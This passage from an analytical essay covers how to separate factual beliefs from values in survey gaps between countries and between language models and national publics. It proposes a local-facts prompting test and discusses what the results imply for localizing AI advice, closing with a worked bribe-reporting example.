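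Philosophers such as R. M. Hare thought a thick word could be split into a description and a value judgment. "Cruel" would mean roughly "causing deep suffering", plus a condemnation. Putnam replied that this description picks out the wrong cases. Before anesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. And someone can be cruel without causing obvious pain, for instance by leading a gifted young person into dissipation to keep them from using their talent. To know which new cases count as cruel, one has to understand what people who use the word object to, so Putnam calls the facts and the objection "entangled".

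One reply is that a thick word may have a real but inexact descriptive part. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in *From Thick to Thin* (2009) that such a word can specify only the general kind of feature an act must have, while a moral judgment determines which features of that kind count. A simpler option for a survey researcher is to replace the word with a description of the conduct.

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey includes a question about how many of the country's state authorities are involved in corruption, with options from "none of them" to "all of them". Suppose that officials behave identically in two countries, and that people in both know it. One official in ten sells permits, and another five in ten find jobs for qualified relatives. In the first country, people regard helping a relative as a family duty, so they answer "few of them". In the second, they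 regard it as an abuse of office and answer "most of them". The whole difference comes from their standards for what is corrupt, even though the question is worded as a request for a count.

Descriptive questions would reveal this. The researcher could ask respondents how many officials out of 100 took money for a permit last year, how many got a relative a job, and how wrong each practice is. Respondents in the two countries would give the same counts but different judgments, so the analyst would correctly attribute the gap to values. The reply to Putnam succeeds to that extent.

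His argument still applies to the choice of practices. A questionnaire about permits and relatives leaves out campaign donations and officials who take well-paid jobs with companies they used to regulate. If people in one country had those practices in mind when they answered the original item, the descriptive questions would miss the reason for their answers. The researcher can add more practices, but deciding which ones belong on the list requires a value judgment about what officials owe the public.

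Putnam seems right that no list of concrete questions is equivalent to "corrupt", but an analyst needs only enough of them to find out where most of a gap comes from. Putnam did not object to distinguishing facts from values for a particular purpose. He objected to the assumption that every judgment must be one or the other, and his objection applies to a calculation that forces each answer into one of two columns.

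### Reporting a range

As already suggested for items on which coders disagree, the practical solution is to count every disputed item first as a belief and then as a value. The disputed items should also include any whose wording includes a judgment as well as a description, and any that people have an obvious motive to answer expressively. The analyst should list these items before looking at the gaps, because anyone who has seen the gaps can choose the items that produce the result they want.

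All the items and figures in this table are invented:

| Item | Gap between A and B, in points | Status | Belief part, disputed items as beliefs | Belief part, disputed items as values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has extreme poverty in the world fallen since 1990? | 10 | Belief | 10 | 10 |
| Did the United States invade Iraq mainly for oil? | 20 | Disputed, may express a view of the United States | 20 | 0 |
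| Are most United Nations officials corrupt? | 30 | Disputed, "corrupt" also judges | 30 | 0 |
| Should the government redistribute income? | 25 | Mixed, belief about luck measured | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Is divorce morally acceptable? | 15 | Value | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 70.5 | 20.5 |

The redistribution item isn't disputed, because the survey measured a relevant belief and the swap between A and B gave 10.5 points. The analyst should report that beliefs account for between about 21 and 71 percent of the gap. If $G$ is the total gap, $B$ the belief part that nobody disputes and $U$ the gap on disputed items, the ends of the range are

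$$\text{low}=\frac{B}{G}\qquad\qquad \text{high}=\frac{B+U}{G}$$

so its width is simply the disputed part of the total, here 50 points out of 100.

The data can't show whether beliefs account for most of the gap between the two countries or only a small part of it, because the estimate ranges from 21 to 71 percent depending on the coding. The two ends of this range come from extreme coding decisions, so it isn't a confidence interval, and it doesn't cover sampling error or beliefs the survey never measured. Either figure alone would reflect the coder's decisions more than the difference between the countries. Reporting the midpoint, 45.5 percent, isn't justified either, because nothing suggests that the truth lies in the middle.

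More evidence narrows the range. Suppose another survey asked the same people in each country about both corruption at the United Nations and specific practices there. If swapping their answers about the practices removes 18 of the 30 points, those 18 now count as belief in both calculations, and only 12 remain in dispute. The low end of the range rises from 20.5 to 38.5 percent.

The item about Iraq needs a new experiment. Paying respondents won't work, because no official record can establish why a government went to war. Researchers could instead let a random half of respondents say what they think of the United States before answering the item. Suppose the gap on the item is 15 points in that half and 20 in the other. If we assume the treatment removed the expressive answers, 15 points are belief and 5 belong in the remainder. The range for the whole set would then be 53.5 to 65.5 percent.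 An analyst who can run only one of these follow-ups should usually choose the item with the largest disputed gap, which here is the one about corruption.

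## Measuring the belief share of a gap between a model and a country

An analyst comparing a language model with a country cannot swap beliefs between survey records, as they could with two countries, because a model has no respondents. One substitute is to run the model many times and treat each run as a respondent. Libovický (2026) did this in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, with four small open models and 143 World Values Survey items.

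Answers in the models' runs were not linked the way they are in a population. In any country, people who give a certain answer to one question tend to give certain answers to others, and Libovický measured how much this pattern differed between groups. The six countries in the study were at most 0.95 apart. The models, questioned in English, were between 1.17 and 2.13 away from the United States, and in most setups their answers were more tightly linked than people's. A swap depends on how closely a belief goes with an attitude, so a belief share calculated from these runs would largely reflect that artificial consistency. Personas may not solve the problem, since *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites recent work in which neither personas nor training on survey data reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

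An analyst can ask a model the same survey question with and without a certain fact, in separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second. An information experiment that would require nearly 20,000 interviews per country with people then takes only computing time.

### Answering as itself or for someone else

A model can answer an item directly or predict how somebody else would answer it. In *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, Zahraei and Asgari (2025) compared three ways of asking a model questions from MENAValues, their benchmark of 864 survey items from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The neutral version gave only the question. The persona version told the model to imagine being an average person of a given nationality, and the observer version asked how such a person would respond.

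Wording strongly affected the models' answers. When the seven models answered without giving reasons, their answers to the neutral and persona versions differed by an average of 13 to 23 percent of the scale. Their answers to the persona and observer versions differed by 9 to 21 percent, although both asked for the same country's opinion. For comparison, the models' answers differed from those of the countries' own people by an average of 24 to 31 percent of the scale.

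The analyst needs the neutral version to measure a belief share. A prediction measures what the model has learned about a country's opinions, which is useful for a project like *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), meant to help researchers collect survey data. But a model could predict perfectly how Russians answer the item on democracy and the economy, so that its predictions show no gap to explain, and still put democracy first whenever it gives advice.

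The neutral version gives the model no country to answer about, which was also the problem with the item about Greece and Italy. Zahraei and Asgari plotted each model's neutral answers beside the answers it gave as a person from each country, and the neutral answers were consistently far from all the others. On country-relative items, the lack of a country may explain part of that distance.

### Simulated respondents who make too few mistakes

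On factual items, a model may differ from a population because the model is right. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, gave an open model the profiles of real people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain and had it answer as each of them. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10 percent interest. Given only details such as age, income and education, the model produced the correct answer, €2,420, nearly 100 percent of the time. When it was also given about 175 of each person's other survey answers, it made some typical mistakes, such as forgetting to compound the interest, but fewer than the real respondents made. It also failed to reproduce people's "don't know" answers. On two financial questions from a Eurobarometer survey of the same countries, the model again outperformed the public.

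Other studies have found the same thing. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) simulated individual Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. On questions with a correct answer, the simulations "tended to display perfect knowledge". In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of what readers learn from science news, people answered 35.2 percent of the questions correctly, while a model answered 91.6 percent correctly without personas and 90.2 percent with them. Adding a "don't know" option and making several other changes lowered the model's score to 39.1 percent.

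Matching the average is not enough, though. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model still did not simulate real students faithfully after its correct answers were randomly changed to wrong ones until its accuracy equaled theirs, 68.7 percent.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), a model beat people on published general-knowledge questions, 81 percent to 63, but did slightly worse than people on new, unpublished ones, 60 percent to 65. Part of the models' advantage may therefore come from having seen the questions in training. None of these studies used political facts like those in Pew's surveys, so the size of the effect on GlobalOpinionQA is unknown.

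Supplying facts to a model can't close a gap that exists because the model is more accurate than the public. If most people in a country believe world poverty has risen, and the model correctly answers that it has fallen, the whole gap is a difference in belief. To equalize beliefs, the analyst would have to tell the model to assume that poverty has risen.

### The local-facts test

The following test is a proposal, and nobody seems to have published one like it. For each item, the analyst questions the model under four conditions, in a new conversation each time:

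1. the item as the pollsters wrote it, with no country and no persona,
2. the item after a short list of relevant facts about the country, which the prompt does not name,
3. the item after an equally long list of irrelevant facts about the same country, such as its rainfall and the length of its railways,
4. the item after the list from the second condition, filled in with another country's figures.

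If $P_0$ is the model's distribution of answers to the plain item, $P_F$ its distribution after a list of facts $F$, and $C$ the country's distribution, the fraction of the distance that closes is

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{D(P_0,C)-D(P_F,C)}{D(P_0,C)}$$

The table applies this to Russia and the item on democracy and the economy. The first row uses the percentages that Durmus and colleagues report, and the model's answers in the other rows are invented.

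| Condition | Model chooses the economy | Distance from Russia | Distance closed | Percentage points closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item alone | 1.35% | 0.78 | | |
| Local facts | 40% | 0.38 | 50% | 47% |
| Irrelevant facts | 10% | 0.66 | 15% | 11% |
| Another country's facts | 3% | 0.75 | 4% | 2% |

Local facts close half the distance between the model and the country, but irrelevant facts close 15 percent, so the relevant content accounts for about 35 percent. This subtraction is a rough correction because distances don't add up exactly. The last row shows that the answer depends on which country's wages and courts the list describes.

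The irrelevant-facts control is needed because models react to details that should make no difference. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that models' answers to factual questions changed when they were given unrelated information about the person asking. Sometimes the model refused to answer because the question did not seem relevant to that person. The analyst should also report how often the model refuses under each condition.

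*NaijaFacts* (2026) is a good template for the lists, although it tests knowledge rather than opinions. It uses the same factual questions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, takes the answers from official statistics, and records the source and reference year of each. The analyst also has to look up the year of the original surveys, because Russians interviewed in 2012 were reacting to the wages and elections of that time. The lists should leave out poll results, which could reveal the answer, and words like "corrupt" that both describe and judge.

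Official figures can also differ from what people believe, as they did for executive pay in the United States. A list with the official figure shows how the model would answer if it took the real circumstances into account. Only a list with the public's estimate equalizes beliefs, as a belief share requires. Where surveys have measured such beliefs, the analyst should run both versions and report them separately. (Whether a model *should* share a false belief is another matter.)

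The second version is harder to carry out because the prompt has to present the false figure as a supposition, and the model may still answer using the true one. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that models struggle to "unknow" things when a persona requires it.

A model's tendency to put nearly all its probability on one answer can also limit how much of the gap closes. If the model puts 99 percent on the economy after being given the local facts, it matches the Russian majority. But 17 percent of Russians chose otherwise, so a distance of 0.26 remains and the share closed is only 67 percent. The remaining third comes from the model's lack of variation, not from values. This is a realistic worry, since the answers of Peng and colleagues' simulations varied less than those of the people they represented on 154 of 164 measures. Reporting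 the difference in percentage points alongside the distance makes the problem visible.

### Why the facts come without the country's name

Writing "Russia" in the prompt would be a simpler way to supply the facts, but the name also brings in everything else the model has learned to associate with Russians. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes this problem in general terms: something a person has lived with is only a verbal cue to a model, and the cue can activate other characteristics that nobody mentioned. If naming Russia makes the model choose the economy, the reason could be low wages or a cliché about Russians and strong leaders. The 2023 result on sex between unmarried adults, where naming Russia made the model far more disapproving than Russians are, looks like the effect of a cliché.

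Giving a model more information about people doesn't necessarily make its simulations of them less stereotyped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers from Peng and colleagues' detailed simulations differed from the real people's answers by an average of 0.25, but from the answers of simulations given only demographic details by an average of 0.13.

Naming a country in the prompt may not bring a model's answers close to those of its people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, researchers told five models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. A prompt optimized with example answers reduced the ratio to 1.94.

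Even with the name left out, a model may recognize Russia from its population and average wage. The analyst can round the figures, omit the most distinctive ones, and ask the model in a separate conversation which country the list describes. Value items provide another check, because facts about wages and courts shouldn't affect whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. If the model's answer to that item also moves toward disapproval, the model has probably guessed the country or is drawing on a stereotype about similar countries.

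A fifth condition that gives only the name is easy to add. If the name moves the answer much further than the facts do, the difference roughly measures what the name contributes beyond those facts.

### The noise floor

A model's answers also change for reasons unrelated to facts or values. The size of these changes is the test's *noise floor*, and a result smaller than this cannot be distinguished from noise.

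One cause is how the software turns the model's probabilities into text. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next word or part of a word, so the model gives the same answer every time. *Sampling* draws at random from the probable continuations, so its answers vary between runs. Libovický compared both, with and without asking the model to reason first, by putting the average answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculating the mean squared difference, which is the average of the squared differences on each item. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, questioned in English, with two pairs of countries for comparison.

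| Comparison | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 |
| Mistral and United States, sampling, with reasoning | 0.022 |
| Mistral and United States, sampling, number only | 0.041 |
| Mistral and United States, greedy, number only | 0.094 |
| Mistral and United States, greedy, with reasoning | 0.188 |

When the model is asked to reason and its answers are sampled, it appears as close to Americans as the British are to the Czechs. Switching the same model to greedy decoding, while still asking it to reason, makes it appear nearly three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians. Greedy decoding probably exaggerates the distance because the model's one fixed choice is compared with the average of a divided population.

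The models Libovický tested are small and no longer new, but larger ones have shown similar instability. *Randomness, Not Representation* tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its GlobalOpinionQA items, reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. The resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out a neutral option can also create a preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, it favored some countries over others, but when the scale included a midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

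The instability varies by country, so an analyst can't measure it for one and assume it holds for another. When Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, reversed the options on ten items from the World Values Survey, GPT-4o's agreement with Bangladesh fell from 85 to 62 percent, while its agreement with Germany stayed at 75 percent. Language also affects the answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), switching simulated respondents between Lithuanian and English moved their answers by an average of 0.26 points per item on the survey's rating scales.

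No setting is always best. Asking for reasons brought Mistral's answers closer to those of Americans when Libovický used sampling, but Zahraei and Asgari found that it reduced Llama 3.1's agreement with Middle Eastern and North African countries from 76 to 69 percent.

The analyst should therefore keep the language, decoding method and request for reasoning the same under all four conditions. To measure the noise, the analyst repeats the plain item with trivial changes, such as reversed options and slightly different wording. If those changes alone alter the distance by 0.10, a reduction of 0.08 after adding a list of facts is within the noise. Better still, the analyst can run all four conditions in every format and compare them within each format. If reversing the options adds ten points to every condition, the differences in points between conditions stay the same.

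Sampling adds random error. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples and notes that most earlier studies used between one and ten. But that recommendation is for an average over 143 items. For a single item on which the model is about evenly divided, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 100 answers per condition, and about four with 1,000. With some models, the analyst can read the probability of each option directly, which avoids this error but not the effects of wording.

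*Randomness, Not Representation* also recommends that researchers register their methods in advance. In this test, registering the lists of facts matters most, because an analyst who sees the results first can keep adding facts until the gap closes.

### Reading the result

If the local facts close much of the gap and the controls don't, the model's own priorities probably lead to something like the country's answer once it is given the country's circumstances. The analyst can check this by changing one fact at a time. If the model's answers depend on the facts themselves, lower wages should make it choose the economy more often, and less honest elections should change its answer in some way that makes sense. If any gloomy list produces the same shift, the model may be reacting to the tone.

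A gap that doesn't move may have causes other than a difference in values. The list may lack the belief that matters. The model may already have used the facts, which is likely when an item names its subject, as Pew's question about personal freedoms in the United States does. Or the model may give the same answer whatever it reads. To test for this last possibility, the analyst can describe an invented country where elections are perfectly fair and half the population goes hungry. A model that still puts 98 percent on democracy either gives it near-absolute priority or is repeating a stock answer, and this test can't show which.

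Giving the model true facts can also widen the gap, most obviously when the public is mistaken. People in a country may want longer prison sentences because they think crime is rising when records show it falling. A model given the records will support longer sentences less often than before, which moves its answers further from the public's. If a list with the believed trend then narrows the gap, beliefs explain part of it, even though true facts made it larger. A widening gap can also mean that two differences had been canceling out, for example if the model overestimated the country's wealth but gave prosperity more weight than its people do. The analyst should report the share as negative instead of rounding it up to zero.

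If irrelevant facts close the gap as much as relevant ones, the test provides no evidence that beliefs contribute to the gap. The extra text may have made the model less certain, spreading its answers more evenly and bringing them closer to those of any divided population. Measuring the distance to several countries would show whether this happened. In the example, irrelevant facts raised the model's choice of the economy from 1.35 to 10 percent, which brings it closer to Americans and Turks as well as Russians. If another country's facts work as well as the right ones but irrelevant facts don't, the model is responding to the subject of the list rather than its figures.

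## What the belief share does and does not say about localizing AI

Suppose an analyst accurately finds that beliefs account for 60 percent of the gap between a model and a country. The developer can't decide what to change from that percentage alone, because the belief part of the gap can include both accurate beliefs about different circumstances and mistakes, and the developer should treat the two in opposite ways.

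### What each part of the gap calls for

Where beliefs differ because circumstances differ, the developer should supply local facts. A woman in Ankara who asks whether to keep her savings in lira needs the Turkish inflation rate, and advice based on the American rate will be bad whatever the model's values. The model should look such facts up when she asks rather than learn them in training, because they change.

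Where the public is mistaken about a fact, a model may be right to answer differently. Extreme poverty in the world has fallen since 1990, but suppose 70 percent of a country's people say it has risen. A model that puts 99 percent of its probability on the right answer has a similarity of only 0.32 with that country under GlobalOpinionQA's formula. Training the model to put 70 percent on the wrong answer would raise the similarity to 1, the maximum. Matching the error makes sense only when someone, such as a pollster testing a questionnaire, wants to predict what people think. A user who asks about poverty should get the true trend, perhaps with a remark that most people in her country believe otherwise.

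It isn't always obvious who is mistaken. If a government's statistics office understates inflation, shoppers' estimates may be more accurate than the official figure, so the model should name its source and mention any serious doubts about it. Some beliefs, such as that God exists, can't be settled by evidence a developer could collect, so a model can describe them without correcting them.

For a performance assessment, the model can report who made the judgment and what it is based on. If asked whether a country's courts are any good, it could separately report the share of people who express confidence in them, with the year of the survey, the usual time to a verdict, and an expert rating. In a closed society, it should add that respondents may not have answered freely.

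Where there is a value remainder, the model can adopt the local value, describe it, or stay neutral. Adopting it is difficult when no view has a majority. In GlobalOpinionQA, for example, neither "morally acceptable" nor "morally unacceptable" had a majority among Russians asked about sex between unmarried adults. A model that adopted the more common answer would take a position that most Russians did not choose. A model that matched the whole distribution would randomly tell some Russians that such sex is acceptable and others that it is wrong. Describing the disagreement avoids both problems but is of little help to someone who wants advice.

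### From a large belief share to "local facts are enough"

Even when beliefs account for 90 percent of a gap, a developer may need to do more than supply local facts. True facts won't close a gap that comes from public error, so the differing beliefs would have to be mostly accurate. The remaining 10 percent would also have to be unimportant, which its size doesn't establish. Suppose a benchmark has ten items that contribute equally to the gap. Nine are factual, and the tenth is about whether grown children must take in their aging parents, so the belief share is 90 percent. If half of users' questions in a country concern their families, the one value item could matter in a large part of the model's conversations there.

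The premise most open to dispute is that the model's current values are acceptable in the country. A developer who thinks honesty, equal rights and concern for the user's safety should apply everywhere will accept this premise, but a devout couple who want marriage advice in keeping with their faith may not.

There is some reason to expect such objections. In 2026 The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 models, according to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026). The models were often more secular, and more sympathetic to environmental causes and civil rights, than the average respondent in any single country. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were beyond Sweden on the survey's cultural map. None of the 25 reflected the values of Latin American or African countries. These gaps are not adjusted for differences in factual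 beliefs, and concern for the environment depends partly on beliefs about the climate. But factual beliefs are unlikely to explain all of the difference on religion, abortion and euthanasia.

### From a small belief share to "local values are needed"

The opposite inference needs even more support. The remainder has to consist mostly of values, which isn't guaranteed, and the survey has to show which values the model should apply in a real conversation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the second. The study collected value questionnaires from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who also stated their priorities in concrete situations that they considered realistic and important in their culture. The questionnaire profiles only weakly recovered those priorities, which could reverse from one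 topic to another. Similar answers could also rest on different values. A model trained until it reproduces a country's survey answers might therefore still give advice that people there find strange.

Even a perfect measurement of local values would not establish the moral premise that a model *ought* to advise people by the values most common in their country. Someone who sees a national AI system as similar to a public school, whose character the community may decide, will probably accept this premise. A defender of universal human rights will reject it wherever the common value denies somebody's rights. A liberal may reject it even where the local values are admirable, on the grounds that a user's compatriots have no authority over the advice she gets about her own life. The national average is irrelevant once she has told the model what she values.

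Agarwal and colleagues ran into this conflict when they trained models on PLURAL. The training hardly changed the models' answers on gender equality. One possible reason they give is that matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women, which goes against the models' safety training. They leave open whether such an answer would be faithful representation or harmful bias, and a belief share cannot settle that question.

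### What happens when developers train on values

PLURAL is the best available test of training on values alone, because its makers removed the question groups they judged to be about facts or personal identity. A language model wrote requests for advice for each survey respondent and each remaining question group. Each request came with one reply the respondent would presumably prefer and one they would not. Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for each of five countries to make the preferred kind of reply more likely.

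They tested the results on a benchmark from Karinshak, Hu and colleagues' *LLM-GLOBE* (2024). It has 900 open-ended dilemmas, 100 for each of GLOBE's nine dimensions of culture. Another model scores each reply from 1 to 7, and the average score on each dimension can be compared with a country's GLOBE score. Training reduced the average error by from 15.7 percent for Japan to 27.7 percent for India, while naming the user's country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent. Training two Qwen models for Brazil reduced the error less, by 6.7 and 6.0 percent.

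Agarwal and colleagues don't specify whether the target was GLOBE's "as is" or its "should be" scores. This matters because the two sets of scores are mostly negatively correlated. If they used the "as is" scores, they removed descriptive beliefs from the training data and then graded the models against managers' descriptions of their societies. If they used the "should be" scores, the target may partly reflect what each society lacks.

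They also did not test the effect of removing the descriptive questions, which would require training a second set of models on all 59 groups and comparing it with the first. They compared PLURAL with invented Indian personas, using 5,000 examples of each, and found that PLURAL reduced the error by 18.1 percent and the personas by 7 percent. This is good evidence that real survey answers help, but it does not help decide which survey questions to keep.

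The filter also can't keep beliefs out of the written replies. In one printed example, a Brazilian factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it, arguing that employers in many places may fire her for striking and that an official complaint can bring an investigation without putting her job at direct risk. The other reply says that management can't fire everyone. These are factual claims whose truth depends on Brazilian law and on the factory. A model trained on many such examples may learn a belief about strikes along with a value.

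The 27.7 percent drop in the India model's average error, from 1.304 to 0.943 points, looks less impressive beside two other figures in the paper. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries are on average only 0.494 points apart, so the adapted model was still almost twice as far from India as the countries typically are from one another. The five adapted models were only 0.089 points apart, about 18 percent of the distance between the countries' profiles.

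Most of the India model's improvement seems to come from a shift that the models share, whichever country's answers they learn from. Suppose the India model is about as far from the other four as the average pair of models are from each other, a distance of 0.089. A model trained for one of the other countries would then have an error of at most 0.943 + 0.089, or 1.032, against India's profile. That would be an improvement of at least 0.272 points, about three quarters of the 0.361 that the India model achieved. Another training method, which simply imitates the preferred replies, preserved up to 30 percent of the spread, so the data contain more national variation than the main method retained.

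Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. Of these, 104 compared the adapted models with the original, and they picked the adapted model's reply with an estimated probability of 66 percent. The estimate was 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where it was not significantly better than chance. The researchers had chosen the 36 dilemmas on which the automated scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions. More importantly, evaluators were picking the reply that was more typical of values in their country. They also said which reply fit their own values, but the paper does not report those results. One Japanese evaluator said that society there stresses harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. That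 person would recognize the adapted model's advice as Japanese but might still prefer different advice.

An earlier study had worse results. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained separate versions of small open models on World Values Survey data for ten cultures, then had each version judge whether texts from every culture were offensive. If training had captured something specific to Korea, the Korean version should do best on Korean texts. They measured this as

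$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

where $M_{ji}$ is the score of the version trained for culture $j$ on the texts of culture $i$, and $n$ is the number of cultures. If every version is the best on its own culture's texts, $D$ is 1. It was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, which means that a culture's own version scored on average 24 percent below the best one. But it was 0.92 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so homogenization is not inevitable. Adding short scenarios about social norms raised the figures to 0.89 and 0.94. That fits the finding of Yao and colleagues that people's priorities depend on the situation.

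Adilazuarda and colleagues also found that survey training can damage factual knowledge. On a general test covering subjects such as mathematics and biology, the instruction-trained Llama model's average score fell from 45.4 to 42.8. The base model's scores are harder to interpret. It scored 35.1 before training, 48.7 after training on Bangladeshi answers and 19.7 after training on Turkish ones. Bangladeshi opinions are unlikely to have taught the model biology, so training probably changed how well the models followed the answer format. The researchers suggest the same reason for some of the other collapses. On the same test, PLURAL's Brazil model rose slightly, from 63.2 to 63.7 percent correct.

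If a developer trains a model on belief items, the most likely damage is that the model starts to repeat the surveyed public's mistakes about poverty, crime or vaccines. Neither team tested for this, and a test of mathematics and biology would largely miss it.

### Whether the country is the right unit

The country is a sensible unit for localizing many facts. Criminal law, pensions and the currency are usually the same throughout a country, and a model that knows where a user lives can look them up. The country is a less suitable unit for values, because people in the same country disagree about them.

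*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a study from Ghent University, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries, using 47 questions on values and opinions. The researchers scored how closely each respondent's answers matched each model's. A respondent's country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 social characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained together. Together, country and these characteristics explained between 27.8 and 42.8 percent, so most of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

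The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social makeup. Factors such as Sweden having more graduates than Bulgaria therefore explain little of those differences, and nationality carries information that a list of social characteristics lacks.

The result changed when the researchers used only 21 questions on basic values, in which respondents judge how similar they are to a person who, for example, cares about a certain goal. For most of the models, country then explained much less, both in itself and relative to the social characteristics. The broader set includes views on public questions, and the researchers think those views may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media. The drop would be expected if much of the difference between countries came from beliefs and circumstances. The evidence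 is indirect, though, because the scores measure agreement with a model, and two countries can agree with a model equally often while disagreeing with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 was also an exception, since country explained far more than social characteristics did even on the basic values.

A setting for Bulgarian law would be right for nearly all Bulgarians, but one for "Bulgarian values" would fit many of them badly. A developer can safely use a user's country to choose facts but should be much more careful about using it to choose values.

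### Neutrality as a default

AI models already behave as if their developers had chosen neutrality on many political questions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study conducted before Sweden's 2026 election, in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts across 77 kinds of writing task and 107 political issues. The models favored no party and were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT was the most neutral, while xAI's Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, thinks most of the companies are trying to produce fairly neutral and inoffensive texts.

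This can be consistent with The Economist's finding that models are more progressive than any country's average respondent. Sweden is at the progressive end of the same cultural map, so a text in the middle of Swedish politics may be far from the middle in Nigeria or Peru. The tasks also differed, since a model can balance two sides in an essay but has to pick one point on a survey scale.

Neutrality suits value questions much better than factual ones. A model can set out both sides when asked whether the state should take over private schools, and let the reader choose, but it would mislead the reader if it did the same when asked whether world poverty has fallen. Many political issues involve both facts and values, so a model that is neutral about the whole issue will be too cautious about the facts. It would be better for the model to say what any available evidence shows about how nationalizing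 schools affects pupils' results, and stay neutral on how much equality is worth.

### A bribe demand in two countries

Suppose a man writes that a clerk wants money to issue his building permit, and asks whether he should report it. In country A, an independent agency investigates such complaints. In country B, complaints go to the ministry that employs the clerk, and people who complain sometimes lose their permits or face charges. The probabilities below are invented.

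| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a report stops the demand | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of retaliation | 2% | 30% |

Let $V$ be how much he values stopping the clerk and $C$ how bad retaliation would be for him. Reporting is worthwhile if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

$$p_{\text{stop}}V>p_{\text{ret}}C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{V}{C}>\frac{p_{\text{ret}}}{p_{\text{stop}}}$$

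The ratio on the right is 0.02/0.6, or one thirtieth, in A and 0.3/0.05, or 6, in B. So a man who cares about stopping the clerk exactly as much as he fears retaliation should report in A but not in B. So should anyone else whose ratio of $V$ to $C$ lies between one thirtieth and 6, which probably includes most people. The advice differs between the countries even when people's values are the same. Only someone outside that range, such as an activist in B who is prepared to risk prosecution, should act the same way in both.

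Suppose surveys show that most people in A think reporting is useless. If the agency's record shows otherwise, the model should tell the user so, even though this moves its answer further from local opinion. If most people in B distrust their courts, the model can mention that and cite the source, but the record of what happened to earlier complainants is more useful to the user.

The hardest part is a difference in values. Suppose people in B more often call bribery justifiable. PLURAL states that where a survey respondent took this view, its method produces training examples that defend it. A model trained on enough of them might advise the man to pay. To justify that advice, a developer would have to assume that it is right to recommend a practice because it is commonly accepted, and applicants who can't afford the bribe would have good reason to object. The survey answer may not even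 express a different standard, since some respondents may have been thinking of clerks whose wages arrive months late.

The developer should therefore keep one standard in both countries, give the model the local facts, and leave the weighing of risks to the man. In A, the model should recommend reporting and tell him how. In B, it should advise him not to complain to the ministry for now, and to write down the date, the amount and the clerk's name. He could ask for the official list of fees, try another office if the law allows it, and talk to a lawyer or an anti-corruption group before going further. The model should not tell him to pay in either country.

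A serious objection to this advice is that if everyone in B gets it, nobody will report and the clerks will never stop. The model can tell him this. But if he reported, he alone would risk retaliation, while everyone who needs a permit would benefit, so a developer shouldn't have the model decide for him that he must take that risk. If he says he wants to report anyway, the model should help him do it as safely as possible. It should also ask which city he is in, because one honest prosecutor there could change the probabilities more than any information it has about the whole country.
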